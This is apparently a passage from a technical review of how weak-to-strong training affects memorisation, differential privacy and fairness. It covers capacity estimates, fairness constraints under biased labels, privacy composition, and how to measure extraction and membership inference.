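Models memorise more when they make more passes over their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests this with invented documents, which can't have been in the models' pretraining data. It reports that models could complete almost none of the documents exactly before fine-tuning, but came to reproduce them word for word as training continued. They still could not complete similar documents that the researchers had held back, so the matches did not come from guessing.

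Before training the student, developers can identify many of the passages it is likely to memorise. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith built a classifier that predicts memorisation from how well the untrained model fits a passage and how quickly the model learns it. Removing the 10% of passages with the highest predicted risk cut memorisation of code from 3.72% to 1.87%, and of chatbot conversations from 4.87% to 2.90%. The same method removed almost all memorisation of web text, books and mathematics. Removing a random 10% of passages made little difference.

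In weak-to-strong training, a developer could build the classifier from the small model's fine-tuning run and use it to filter the transfer set, but it will miss some passages that only a larger model memorises. Memorisation by the 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted memorisation by the 14-billion-parameter model with an AUC of 0.965 for web text but only 0.734 for conversations, which are more likely to contain private details.

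### How much can a model store?

Researchers estimate a model's capacity by training it on random data, which it can predict only by memorising. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. More recent estimates are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets of facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8.

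The estimates differ partly because the models trained for different lengths of time on different kinds of data. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. The 0.8 figure is also the amount the models stored in one set of experiments, and they might have been able to store more.

Even at the lowest estimate, 0.8 bits per parameter, a strong student probably has enough capacity to memorise its transfer set. Suppose the set has 10,000 emails, each with 2,000 bits of information that a pretrained model can't predict, or 20 million bits in total. A model with 410 million parameters could store 328 million bits, while one with 14 million could store 11 million. Pretraining will already have used some of this capacity, but fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned before.

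With much larger datasets, capacity begins to matter. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise training data until they reach capacity, and then increasingly learn general patterns instead of individual examples. A larger transfer set should therefore lower the share of records the student memorises, though not necessarily the number.

### Do weak labels protect the transfer set?

The student may memorise less of the transfer set if it learns only from the supervisor's predictions. A supervisor that was not trained on an email gives the phone number in it a low probability, so matching the supervisor's probabilities gives the student little training signal for the number. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, soft labels more than halved memorisation even though the teacher had trained on the same text and memorised some of it. Labels from a supervisor that had not trained on the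 text might reduce memorisation further, though membership inference could still detect which records the student trained on.

This also supports the earlier suspicion that little of the 45% extraction rate in Pawelczyk and colleagues' email experiment came from the weak labels.

If the supervisor writes new text, the student can memorise that instead. In Dankers and Raunak's experiments, 59% of the examples that students had extractively memorised were translations by the teacher that differed from the originals. Given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student produced a German translation of the whole line, including the website "AmarillasLatinas.net" from the missing part. Its teacher did not do this with the same shortened input. This is a convincing case of memorisation because the website's name would be very hard to guess. Text written by a supervisor can still be unsafe,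 because the supervisor can copy private details from its input.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A strong student can also learn its supervisor's wrong labels if it trains for too long. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the best point, which the researchers chose using true labels, raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end.

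Developers usually can't use this method, because they don't have the true labels. Stopping training when the student best matched the weak labels recovered only about a third of the gain on language tasks. The confidence loss described earlier reduced the problem more.

The student learned the *kinds* of mistakes the supervisor makes and repeated them on new cases. Its accuracy often fell before it had seen every example once, so it can't have been memorising individual labels through repetition. A student that trains for many passes over the data can also memorise the wrong label for each record.

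*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for a simple neural network, a student can benefit from stopping early. With ample data, the student at some point early in training gets every correctly labelled training example right, although its overall error on the weak labels is still large. The paper also shows that stopping early is not always necessary when weak labels are limited.

Another option is to give the student fewer mistakes to learn. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes a method that lowers the share of wrong weak labels while keeping the training examples similar to the original data. This similarity matters because the student also has to learn about cases where the supervisor is unsure, and filtering them all out would leave only the easy ones.

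Model size seems to have opposite effects on memorising text and copying a supervisor's mistakes. Larger models memorise more text, but in OpenAI's experiments larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. A large model can often produce a better answer from its pretraining, which makes it less likely to copy a wrong label. But it has no better answer for a stranger's phone number, and can predict the number only by memorising it.

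## Should the safeguard be applied to the supervisor, the student or both?

For privacy, the two safeguards protect different people's records, so a developer needs one for each sensitive dataset. For fairness, both safeguards affect how the student treats different groups, and the student's own safeguard might account for most of the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The missing comparison

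A developer can apply a safeguard to neither model, only the supervisor, only the student, or both. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested all of these except applying it only to the student. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they still describe two strategies with safeguards, and no later study appears to have tested the missing option.

The missing run would show how much a fair supervisor adds. With safeguards on both models, the demographic parity difference fell from about 5 points to about 2 at best. Suppose that a safeguard on the supervisor alone brings it to 4. The missing run could then come out in several ways:

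| Difference with "student only" | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 2 points | The supervisor's safeguard adds nothing once the student has its own |
| 3 points | Each safeguard helps equally with or without the other |
| 4 points | The safeguards work much better together than separately |

In the first case, a developer who can penalise the student has no reason to pay for a fair supervisor.

The strong ceiling is the closest substitute for the missing run, but it learned from true labels. It can therefore show that the penalty works on a large model, but not that the penalty can overcome an unfair supervisor's labels. The missing run would take little extra work, because the unprotected supervisor's labels and the code for the student's penalty already existed.

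Applying the privacy safeguard only to the student would probably give an extraction rate close to the 26% measured when both models had it. When the student had no safeguard, the supervisor's safeguard lowered the student's extraction rate by only one percentage point.

Indirect evidence gives some support to safeguarding the supervisor and some to safeguarding the student. Outside weak-to-strong training, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) compares image teachers that depend on a group attribute to different degrees, and finds that teachers that depend on it less have fairer students. However, its distillation method is designed to pass on this independence, so ordinary weak labels may pass on less of it. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student's own penalty can make up for a teacher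 whose penalty was too weak. Their proof concerns accuracy in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and a fairness penalty may behave differently.

### When a fairness constraint corrects biased labels

If the safeguard is applied only to the student, the student still learns from a supervisor that may be biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under certain conditions, a learner that sees only biased labels but must satisfy equal opportunity still learns the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the learner measures these rates on the biased labels.

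Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. The labels for group A are correct. In group B, the labeller marks 60 of the 100 good applicants as bad, choosing them at random.

| Classifier | Disagreements with the labels | True positive rate on the labels, group A | True positive rate on the labels, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every good applicant | 60 | 100% | 100% |
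| Approves good applicants in A, rejects all of B | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everyone | 440 | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary learner chooses the second classifier because it disagrees with the fewest labels. The constraint rules out that classifier. The learner could now reject group B's good applicants only by rejecting group A's as well, which would add far more disagreements than it would avoid, so the correct classifier is the best remaining choice.

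Let $r$ be group B's share of the population and $\nu$ the share of its positive labels that the labeller turns negative. Let $\eta$ be how often the true outcome goes against even the best classifier. If these wrong labels are the only bias, the constraint recovers the best classifier when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0.$$

In the example, $r = 0.2$, $\nu = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0$, so the left side is 0.76. The condition holds for any $\nu$ below 1 if group B is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter.

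The disadvantaged group has to be fairly small, because the other group's correct labels have to outweigh the wrong ones. If group B made up 600 of the 1,000 applicants and the labeller marked 90% of its good applicants as bad, the correct classifier would disagree with 270 labels. Rejecting everyone would disagree with only 230, so the constrained learner would reject everyone.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, equal shares of good applicants in both groups, and a learner that can use or infer group membership. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions. The extension still requires the best classifier to be fair, and also requires it to be robust in a technical sense.

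Equalised odds, unlike some other constraints, fails in the loan example because the 60 good applicants with wrong labels count as false positives when they are approved. Measured against those labels, the correct classifier has a false positive rate of 37.5% in group B and zero in group A, so the constraint rules it out.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails too. They are right when some of group B's good applicants are missing from the data, but seem to be mistaken when the only problem is wrong labels. The correct classifier approves half of each group regardless of the labels, so it satisfies demographic parity, and it still disagrees with the fewest labels of any classifier that does.

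This matters for weak-to-strong training, where a biased supervisor mislabels people in the transfer set but doesn't remove them. Pawelczyk and colleagues' penalty also targets demographic parity, but this argument depends on the groups having equal true rates, and men and women in the Adult data don't.

### When the same constraint does harm

Blum and Stangl's labeller errs in only one direction, marking positives as negatives. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that enforcing equal opportunity can backfire when one group's labels have errors in both directions.

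In one of their examples, group A has 400 people, all correctly labelled, and group B has 600 people, a quarter of whom have wrong labels. Half of each group is truly positive. Two yes-or-no features divide everyone into four types, and one type is positive in group B but negative in group A, so a single classifier for both groups can't be perfect. The table compares the best single classifiers with a pair of perfect classifiers, one for each group. TPR is the true positive rate.

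| Classifier | TPR on noisy labels, A and B | TPR on true labels, A and B | Accuracy on true labels, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier for each group | 100%, 75% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Single classifier, no constraint | 100%, 50% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 83% |
| Single classifier, equal opportunity | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% | 50%, 83% |

The perfect pair seems to violate equal opportunity because 75 of the 300 positive labels in group B belong to people who are truly negative. A constraint measured on these labels therefore rules out the best possible solution. With a single classifier, the constraint halves accuracy for group A without helping group B. The rates look equal on the noisy labels, but a 17-point gap remains on the true labels.

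Wang and colleagues also found that, on real data, enforcing equal opportunity without accounting for the noise could leave a classifier unable to tell positives from negatives.

They propose to correct the loss and the constraint for each group's error rate. Suppose a classifier approves 300 people in group B, and 225 of them have positive labels. If a quarter of labels are wrong in each direction, the number of true positives $T$ satisfies

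$$0.75\,T + 0.25\,(300 - T) = 225,$$

so $T = 300$, and all the approvals were correct. This version of the method needs the error rates, though Wang and colleagues also give one that doesn't require them in advance. In weak-to-strong training, a developer could estimate the supervisor's error rates from a small sample of true labels in each group.

### A student can satisfy the constraint by copying its supervisor

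A supervisor's mistakes are also rarely random. In the loan example, suppose the supervisor rejects 60 good applicants in group B because they have short credit histories. A strong student can learn this pattern and copy every label.

Such a student has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups when measured against the weak labels. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds on those labels, even though it rejects 60% of the good applicants in group B and none in group A. The constraint therefore has no effect. Blum and Stangl's theorem doesn't apply because it requires the wrong labels to be spread at random among the positives.

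A demographic parity penalty does have an effect here, because it compares approval rates without using the labels, and a student that copies the supervisor approves 50% of group A but only 20% of group B. Demographic parity is therefore the safer choice for the student if the supervisor has no safeguard and the groups have similar true rates.

If the true rates differ, the developer may prefer equal opportunity. A safeguard on the supervisor has its clearest advantage in this case, because equal opportunity is defined in terms of true labels and the supervisor trains on them. The student still might not copy the supervisor closely enough to keep the benefit.

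### How privacy guarantees combine

Suppose a hospital trains its supervisor with $\varepsilon = 3$ and its student with $\varepsilon = 5$, each patient has at most one record per dataset, and $\delta$ is negligible. The student then has these guarantees:

| Design | Patient in the supervisor's training set only | Patient in the transfer set only | Patient in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | None |
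| Supervisor only | 3 | None | None |
| Student only | None | 5 | None |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The 3 carries over by post-processing, and the 5 comes from the student's own training. For a patient in both sets, removing the first record changes the probability of any set of students by a factor of at most $e^3$, and then removing the second changes it by at most another factor of $e^5$, so the combined factor is at most $e^8$. The composition theorem that Zheng and colleagues state also covers the release of both models, so the hospital could publish the supervisor as well without raising the total above 8.

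Adding the two $\varepsilon$ values weakens the privacy guarantee considerably. An observer who starts out 1% sure that a patient's records were used could become up to 17% sure with $\varepsilon = 3$, 60% with 5 and 97% with 8. The hospital can avoid the addition by assigning each patient to only one of the datasets. It could also lower the two values to 1 and 2, so that patients in both datasets have a total of 3, but training would then need more noise.

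A safeguard on the student alone does not protect the supervisor's training set. Changing one record in that set can slightly change the supervisor and, through it, every weak label. The student's guarantee limits the effect of changing one transfer record, but in this case all of them may change. With 10,000 transfer records, adding up the privacy losses gives an $\varepsilon$ of 50,000, which offers no protection.

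### What private training costs

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, shows how much computation it takes to train a model privately from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was then the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained it on 2,048 of its own AI chips for 100,000 updates, each averaging about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The total was about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset.

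The benchmarks below test school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing a plausible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and trivia.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, not private | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, not private | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss on trivia is especially large, probably because private training limits what the model learns from any single sequence, and a fact that appears in only one document is hard to tell apart from a personal detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about a related problem, that private training may lead models to make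 up more facts.

In return, Google could not detect any memorisation when it tested the model on about a million training samples. The formal guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ applies to each sequence, not to each person or document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so even a document that fits in one sequence could have a total $\varepsilon$ of 14.

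Private fine-tuning is much less demanding, and how much it reduces accuracy depends heavily on the settings. Zheng and colleagues used DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 4$ to fine-tune all the weights of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model. Accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 95.1% to 75.9%. On a task with three possible answers, it fell from 87.8% to 33.5%, about the level of random guessing.

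But their batches contained only 32 examples. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that batch size is one of the most important settings, and that settings suited to ordinary fine-tuning do badly in private training. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the examples' gradients and divides by the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. A larger batch also uses each record more often, which requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$, but the net effect is still less noise. With large batches and a high learning rate, a private GPT-2 with $\varepsilon = 3$ scored about 62 on a text-writing benchmark, compared with about 65 for an earlier model without privacy.

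Memory need not be an obstacle either, though it kept Pawelczyk and colleagues from training their 1-billion-parameter models privately. DP-SGD has to know the length of each example's gradient before it can cap it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that gradient has about 16.8 million entries. Li, Tramèr and colleagues avoid storing it with a method called ghost clipping. In the simplest case, the gradient is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $g$ at its output, so its length is just

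$$\|g a^\top\| = \|g\|\,\|a\|.$$

This takes only 8,192 numbers. Training then applies the cap by weighting each example's loss, and runs an ordinary backward pass. Li, Tramèr and colleagues extend the method to sequences, where private training needs almost the same memory as ordinary training but requires one extra backward pass per batch.

### Why a larger model may cope better with the noise

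In theory, private training should hurt larger models more. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It is about 5.4 times as long for a model with 410 million parameters as for one with 14 million.

Yet Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that larger pretrained models gave better results after private fine-tuning. One reason is that they have already learned much of what they need in pretraining, so they have less to learn from the private data. Fine-tuning also works better when it resembles pretraining. On film reviews, having the model fill in "awesome" or "terrible" instead of training a new classification head raised accuracy after private fine-tuning by 3 to 5 points.

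Another possible reason is that fine-tuning mostly changes a model along a few directions. Zheng and colleagues used 32 directions for the film reviews. Random noise spreads over all 125 million directions, so only about a two-thousandth of its length falls in those 32. The rest of the noise may do little harm if the model's answers hardly depend on the other directions.

Zheng and colleagues try to exploit this by adding noise only along the useful directions, and report 93.2% accuracy on the film reviews. But choosing the directions from private data also requires noise, and the method behind that result seems to leave this step unprotected. When they added the noise, accuracy fell to 78.9%. When they chose the directions from a different set of reviews, which they treated as public, accuracy was 90.1%, so a developer with similar public data could get most of the benefit safely.

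This suggests that in weak-to-strong training, the student may lose less accuracy from private training than the supervisor does. The evidence comes from models with hundreds of millions of parameters learning from true labels, so it's only a rough guide to much larger students learning from weak labels.

### What each design requires

| Design | Whose group membership the fairness safeguard needs | Labels available to the fairness safeguard | Control over the student's training |
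|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody's | None needed | Not needed |
| Supervisor only | People in the supervisor's training set | True | Not needed |
| Student only | People in the transfer set | Weak | Needed |
| Both | People in both sets | True for the supervisor, weak for the student | Needed |

Private training doesn't require group membership or true labels, but using DP-SGD on the student requires control over the student's training. A hospital that sends its weak labels to another company for fine-tuning may not have that control. It can still protect the supervisor's training set, but should then use a transfer set with no sensitive records.

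If a bank controls both models, the penalty on the student is probably the better place to start, because it acts directly on the model the bank will use. The bank could then train a second student with the same penalty on labels from a fair supervisor, and compare the two students on true labels to see whether the extra safeguard makes a difference.

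## How should fairness, privacy and memorisation be measured after transfer?

The bank's comparison of two students could favour either one, depending on which labels and records it uses. With some common choices, a careless supervisor can look fairer than an accurate student, and a student that leaks more than its supervisor can get a high "recovery" score.

### Random errors can look like fairness

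Suppose that 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a loan would repay it. Perfect labels then have a demographic parity difference of 0.20. Now suppose that the supervisor gets 20% of the labels wrong in each group, at random. Its approval rates are

$$\text{men: } 0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 50\%, \qquad \text{women: } 0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 38\%,$$

so the difference falls to 0.12. In general, flipping a share $\rho$ of the labels multiplies the difference by $1-2\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the labels are coin tosses, which satisfy demographic parity exactly.

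A strong student that corrects all of these errors brings the difference back to 0.20. The student then looks less fair than its supervisor, even though it rejects no good applicants and the supervisor rejected a fifth of them in each group. Training the supervisor privately could have the same effect, because the noise in DP-SGD tends to cause extra errors.

Equalised odds avoids this problem. The supervisor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and the student has 100% and 0% in both, so neither model has a gap. But these rates require true labels, which weak-to-strong training is meant to do without. Using the weak labels instead gives the wrong answer:

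| Model | Parity difference | Gap in true positive rates, true labels | Gap in true positive rates, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that corrects every error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |

The last column compares each model with the supervisor's answers, so the supervisor scores perfectly. Among people with positive weak labels, 80% of the men would repay but only 63% of the women would. A student that approves exactly the people who would repay therefore seems to miss a larger share of women than men.

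To measure the gap in true positive rates between two groups, the developer needs true labels for the test set, even if there were none for training. With 200 applicants who would repay in each group and true positive rates near 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 3,100 such applicants per group, which means labelling more than 10,000 people in a group where 30% would repay. A bank can't get true labels for the people it rejected, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

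### Faults of the Adult dataset

The main fairness result for weak-to-strong training comes from the Adult dataset. One of its known weaknesses is that only about 24% of the people in it earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is correct about 76% of the time and has no gap on either fairness measure. A strong fairness penalty can push a model towards this useless solution without a large loss of accuracy, so researchers should also report the share of high earners the model correctly identifies.

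The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary. It was a high income in 1994, equivalent to roughly $110,000 today. Frances Ding and colleagues, who rebuilt the dataset from census records in 2021, showed that the measured gaps between groups depend considerably on the threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this rebuilt version but kept the threshold at $50,000. Repeating their experiment at several thresholds would be an easy way to check how general the result is.

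Removing the sex column from Adult would not hide a person's sex, because another column contains the values "husband" and "wife". Adult has also been public for decades, so a language model's pretraining data may include some of its records, along with the answers. A student that has memorised those answers would seem unusually good at correcting its supervisor.

### A ratio can reward leaking

The performance gap recovered works for accuracy because the strong ceiling is normally better than the supervisor. For privacy, the ceiling may be worse. Suppose that the supervisor has an extraction rate of 14%, the student 26% and the ceiling 30%. The first two are rates that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured, but the third is invented for illustration. The formula gives

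$$\frac{26-14}{30-14} = 0.75,$$

or 75% "recovery", although the student leaks more than its supervisor. A student with an extraction rate of only 10% would score −25%.

The ratio is also unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar values. If the supervisor's demographic parity difference is 5 points, the student's is 4 and the ceiling's is 4.5, the student has recovered 200% of the gap. If another training run puts the ceiling at 4.9, the figure becomes 1,000%, and at 5.1 it becomes −1,000%. It is safer to report the values for all three models and the differences in percentage points.

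### Which baselines to include

The strong model should be tested before any fine-tuning, because it may already reproduce some of the fine-tuning text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Enron emails from their pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, the models with 1, 2.8 and 12 billion parameters reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.76%, 1.3% and 3.07% of the emails. If the largest model reproduced 4% after fine-tuning on these emails, the increase would be only about 1 percentage point.

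A second baseline is a model of the student's size, trained on the transfer set with true labels or the original text. It separates the effect of the weak labels from the effect of model size. In the distillation experiments by Borkar and colleagues, for example, comparison with an ordinary model of the student's size shows that more than half of the fall in memorisation from teacher to student came from using a smaller model.

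In weak-to-strong training, the student is larger than its supervisor, which could increase memorisation and hide a benefit of the weak labels. Suppose that a supervisor memorises 1% of its data, the student 2% and a model of the student's size trained on the original text 5%. The student memorises twice as much as its supervisor, but less than half as much as it would have without the weak labels. The strong ceiling in Pawelczyk and colleagues' privacy experiment can't serve as the same-size baseline, because its leakage was measured on the supervisor's training set.

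Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Borkar and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.005 points for their student's memorisation rate, which is almost exactly what one would expect from testing a million passages on a single model and doesn't include the variation between training runs. They also trained three students and three ordinary models, and found 494 passages that all three ordinary models memorised and none of the students did. This is better evidence that distillation changed what the model memorised.

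Researchers should retrain the supervisor as well as the students. Five students trained on labels from one supervisor inherit its peculiarities, so they may agree more than students of different supervisors would. For fairness, recording the sign of each gap also helps. If one run favours men by 1 point and the next favours women by 1 point, the average absolute gap is 1 point, although the training favours neither group consistently.

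### Four ways to count memorised text

Common measures of memorisation can rank different texts as the most worrying. The table below shows invented results for three 50-token continuations of emails.

| Continuation | Exact match | Matching tokens | Chance of producing the exact text | Chance without training on the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard legal disclaimer | Yes | 100% | 90% | 88% |
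| Signature with a phone number | No | 72% | 16% | Almost 0 |
| Polite reply to an invitation | No | 40% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The disclaimer ranks highest on the first three measures, but training on that email had almost no effect on it. The real leak is the signature, which the exact-match test does not detect.

Borkar and colleagues use exact matching, which is easy to interpret but counts a continuation with one wrong token as a complete failure. Pawelczyk and colleagues use the share of matching tokens, which gives partial credit but treats all tokens alike. If 10 of the 50 tokens are a phone number, a model that gets only the number wrong scores 80%, while a model that gets only the number right scores 20%.

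These two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose one model completes 20 of 100 emails exactly and matches 10% of the tokens in the others, while another completes none exactly but matches 45% of the tokens in every email. The first has the higher exact-match rate (20% to 0%), but the second has the higher share of matching tokens (45% to 28%).

Both tests usually take the model's most likely token at each step, although people often use models with random sampling. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability $p_z$ of producing the exact text in one attempt. The chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

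$$1-(1-p_z)^n.$$

In one example, Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so it failed the standard test. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so an attacker would need 14 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This measure takes no more compute than the standard one, since a single pass through the text gives the probability of every token.

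The choice of measure reversed one comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher exact-match rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model with the same pretraining data, but an attacker who could try repeatedly could extract text more easily from GPT-Neo.

The standard test also missed more memorised text in larger models. With enough attempts, the extraction rate rose from 1.3% to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 3.07% to 16.07% for the 12-billion-parameter one. The gap between the models was therefore 1.8 points on the standard test but 7 points with repeated attempts. Comparing a small supervisor with a large student on the standard test could similarly underestimate how much more the student leaks.

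Evaluators still have to decide how probable an output must be to count as memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes this an explicit threshold. At a probability of 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts on average to extract the text, which may be acceptable for a stock phrase but not for a credit card number that an attacker can check. According to the same paper, these tests suit text-continuation models better than chatbots. A student fine-tuned as a chatbot might reply to the start of an email instead of continuing it, and get a low score without having forgotten anything.

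With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on emails it had not seen. Even over a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of these emails had at least a 10% chance of being reproduced, compared with over 5% of the training emails. But the unseen emails came from a 2007 dataset for testing spam filters, whose messages may be harder to predict than office correspondence. Enron emails left out of training would have been a better comparison.

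### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

Counterfactual memorisation deals with predictable text directly. For a passage $x$, it is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x) \mid \text{trained with } x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(x) \mid \text{trained without } x\big],$$

where $L$ measures how well a model predicts the passage, and each average is over many training runs. For the disclaimer in the table the difference is 2 points if $L$ is the chance of producing the exact text, and for the signature it is 16.

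This is the best of the four measures for deciding whether training caused a leak, but it requires a lot of extra training. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train 50 extra models to test 50 passages. They propose a substitute that needs no retraining. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after random openings. "John Doe" is likely to follow "The murder was committed by", but the name is also common elsewhere, so its ratio is lower than that of a rare name.

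On the 50 passages, this ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the text that the usual definition counts as memorised could simply be common. The figure was about 40% even in a test set of passages that each appeared only once in the training data.

Reasoning can still look like memorisation when measured by this ratio. "Thursday, Friday" is much more likely after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" than after a random opening, but a model can continue the list without having memorised a particular document. The ratio is therefore useful for removing common phrases, while retraining gives better evidence about the rest.

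*TRAP* (2026) describes a form of retraining that can use two models instead of dozens. Researchers split the data in half at random, train one model on each half in the same way, and use each model as the comparison for the other's data. Results from a single pair are noisy.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares counterfactual memorisation with a stricter measure, contextual memorisation. This counts a passage as memorised only if the model predicts it better than a model trained without the passage ever does during training. Using the comparison model's best prediction avoids exaggerating the difference when that model has trained for too long and become worse at predicting new text.

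After transfer, "trained without the passage" can refer to the student or to its supervisor. To measure what the student memorised from the transfer set, we should remove the passage from that set. To measure what came through the supervisor, we should remove it from the supervisor's training set and keep the transfer set fixed. Researchers could train two supervisors on different halves of the private data, have both label the same transfer set, and train one student from each. If each student predicts its own supervisor's half better than the other student does, the difference must have come through the labels.

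### Calibrating a membership test

A simple membership inference attack uses one error threshold for every record, so it can misclassify records that are easy to predict as records the student trained on. Suppose a routine email has an error of 0.5 whether or not the student trained on it, while an unusual email has an error of 2 if the student trained on it and 4 if it didn't. With a threshold of 1, the attack always classifies the routine email as a member and the unusual one as a non-member. Calibration solves this by training reference models with and without each record, which gives the attacker a separate standard for each email.

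Jagielski and colleagues tried calibrating an attack on students both with reference teachers alone and by repeating the whole distillation for each reference model. The first method relies on teachers and students making similar predictions, which is risky in weak-to-strong training because a large student's confidence may differ greatly from its small supervisor's. The reference models should therefore be full-size students trained in the same way as the one under test.

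Membership inference attacks also get stronger with more reference models, but the gains shrink. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). Going from 1 to 8 reference models trained with each record raised AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

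Whether larger models looked more exposed depended on how much data they trained on. When larger models trained on proportionally more text, as is usual in pretraining, AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with 1 billion. When all the models trained on the same 8.3 million passages, the larger ones were more exposed. The second comparison is closer to weak-to-strong training, where the transfer set doesn't normally grow with the student.

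Repetition also increased the risk. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A result from pretraining, where models often see each passage once, may therefore understate the risk in fine-tuning.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how exposed a passage was to membership inference and how easy it was to extract, so a developer who wants to measure both risks has to run both tests.

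### Average results can hide the people most at risk

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) uses an extreme example to show that a training procedure can look almost perfectly private on average while giving one person no privacy at all. The procedure publishes whether that person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test of 50,000 people, the share of members that an attack finds can then exceed its false positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000.

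The difference was nearly as large on real data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a strong attack found 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to calculate the rates separately for each photograph, and the attack detected the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

Training 20,000 models is rarely practical, so they recommend planting records that imitate the most exposed ones. Their test with 500 deliberately mislabelled photographs, each included in the training sets of a random half of 64 models, closely reproduced the worst-case result. Testing the 500 most exposed real photographs instead gave only 63%, because few of them were as exposed as the worst one.

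Mislabelled records can work as test cases in the supervisor's training set, because the supervisor trains on their labels directly. They would make poor test cases in the transfer set, where the supervisor replaces their labels. Records planted there need unusual content, such as an email with an invented name and account number.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences without formal guarantees. Two used distillation, and in one of those the student trained only on synthetic images. The original style of evaluation had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. All five defences did worse than DP-SGD with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. If weak labels seem to protect privacy, a student trained using DP-SGD with similarly little noise is therefore a useful extra comparison.

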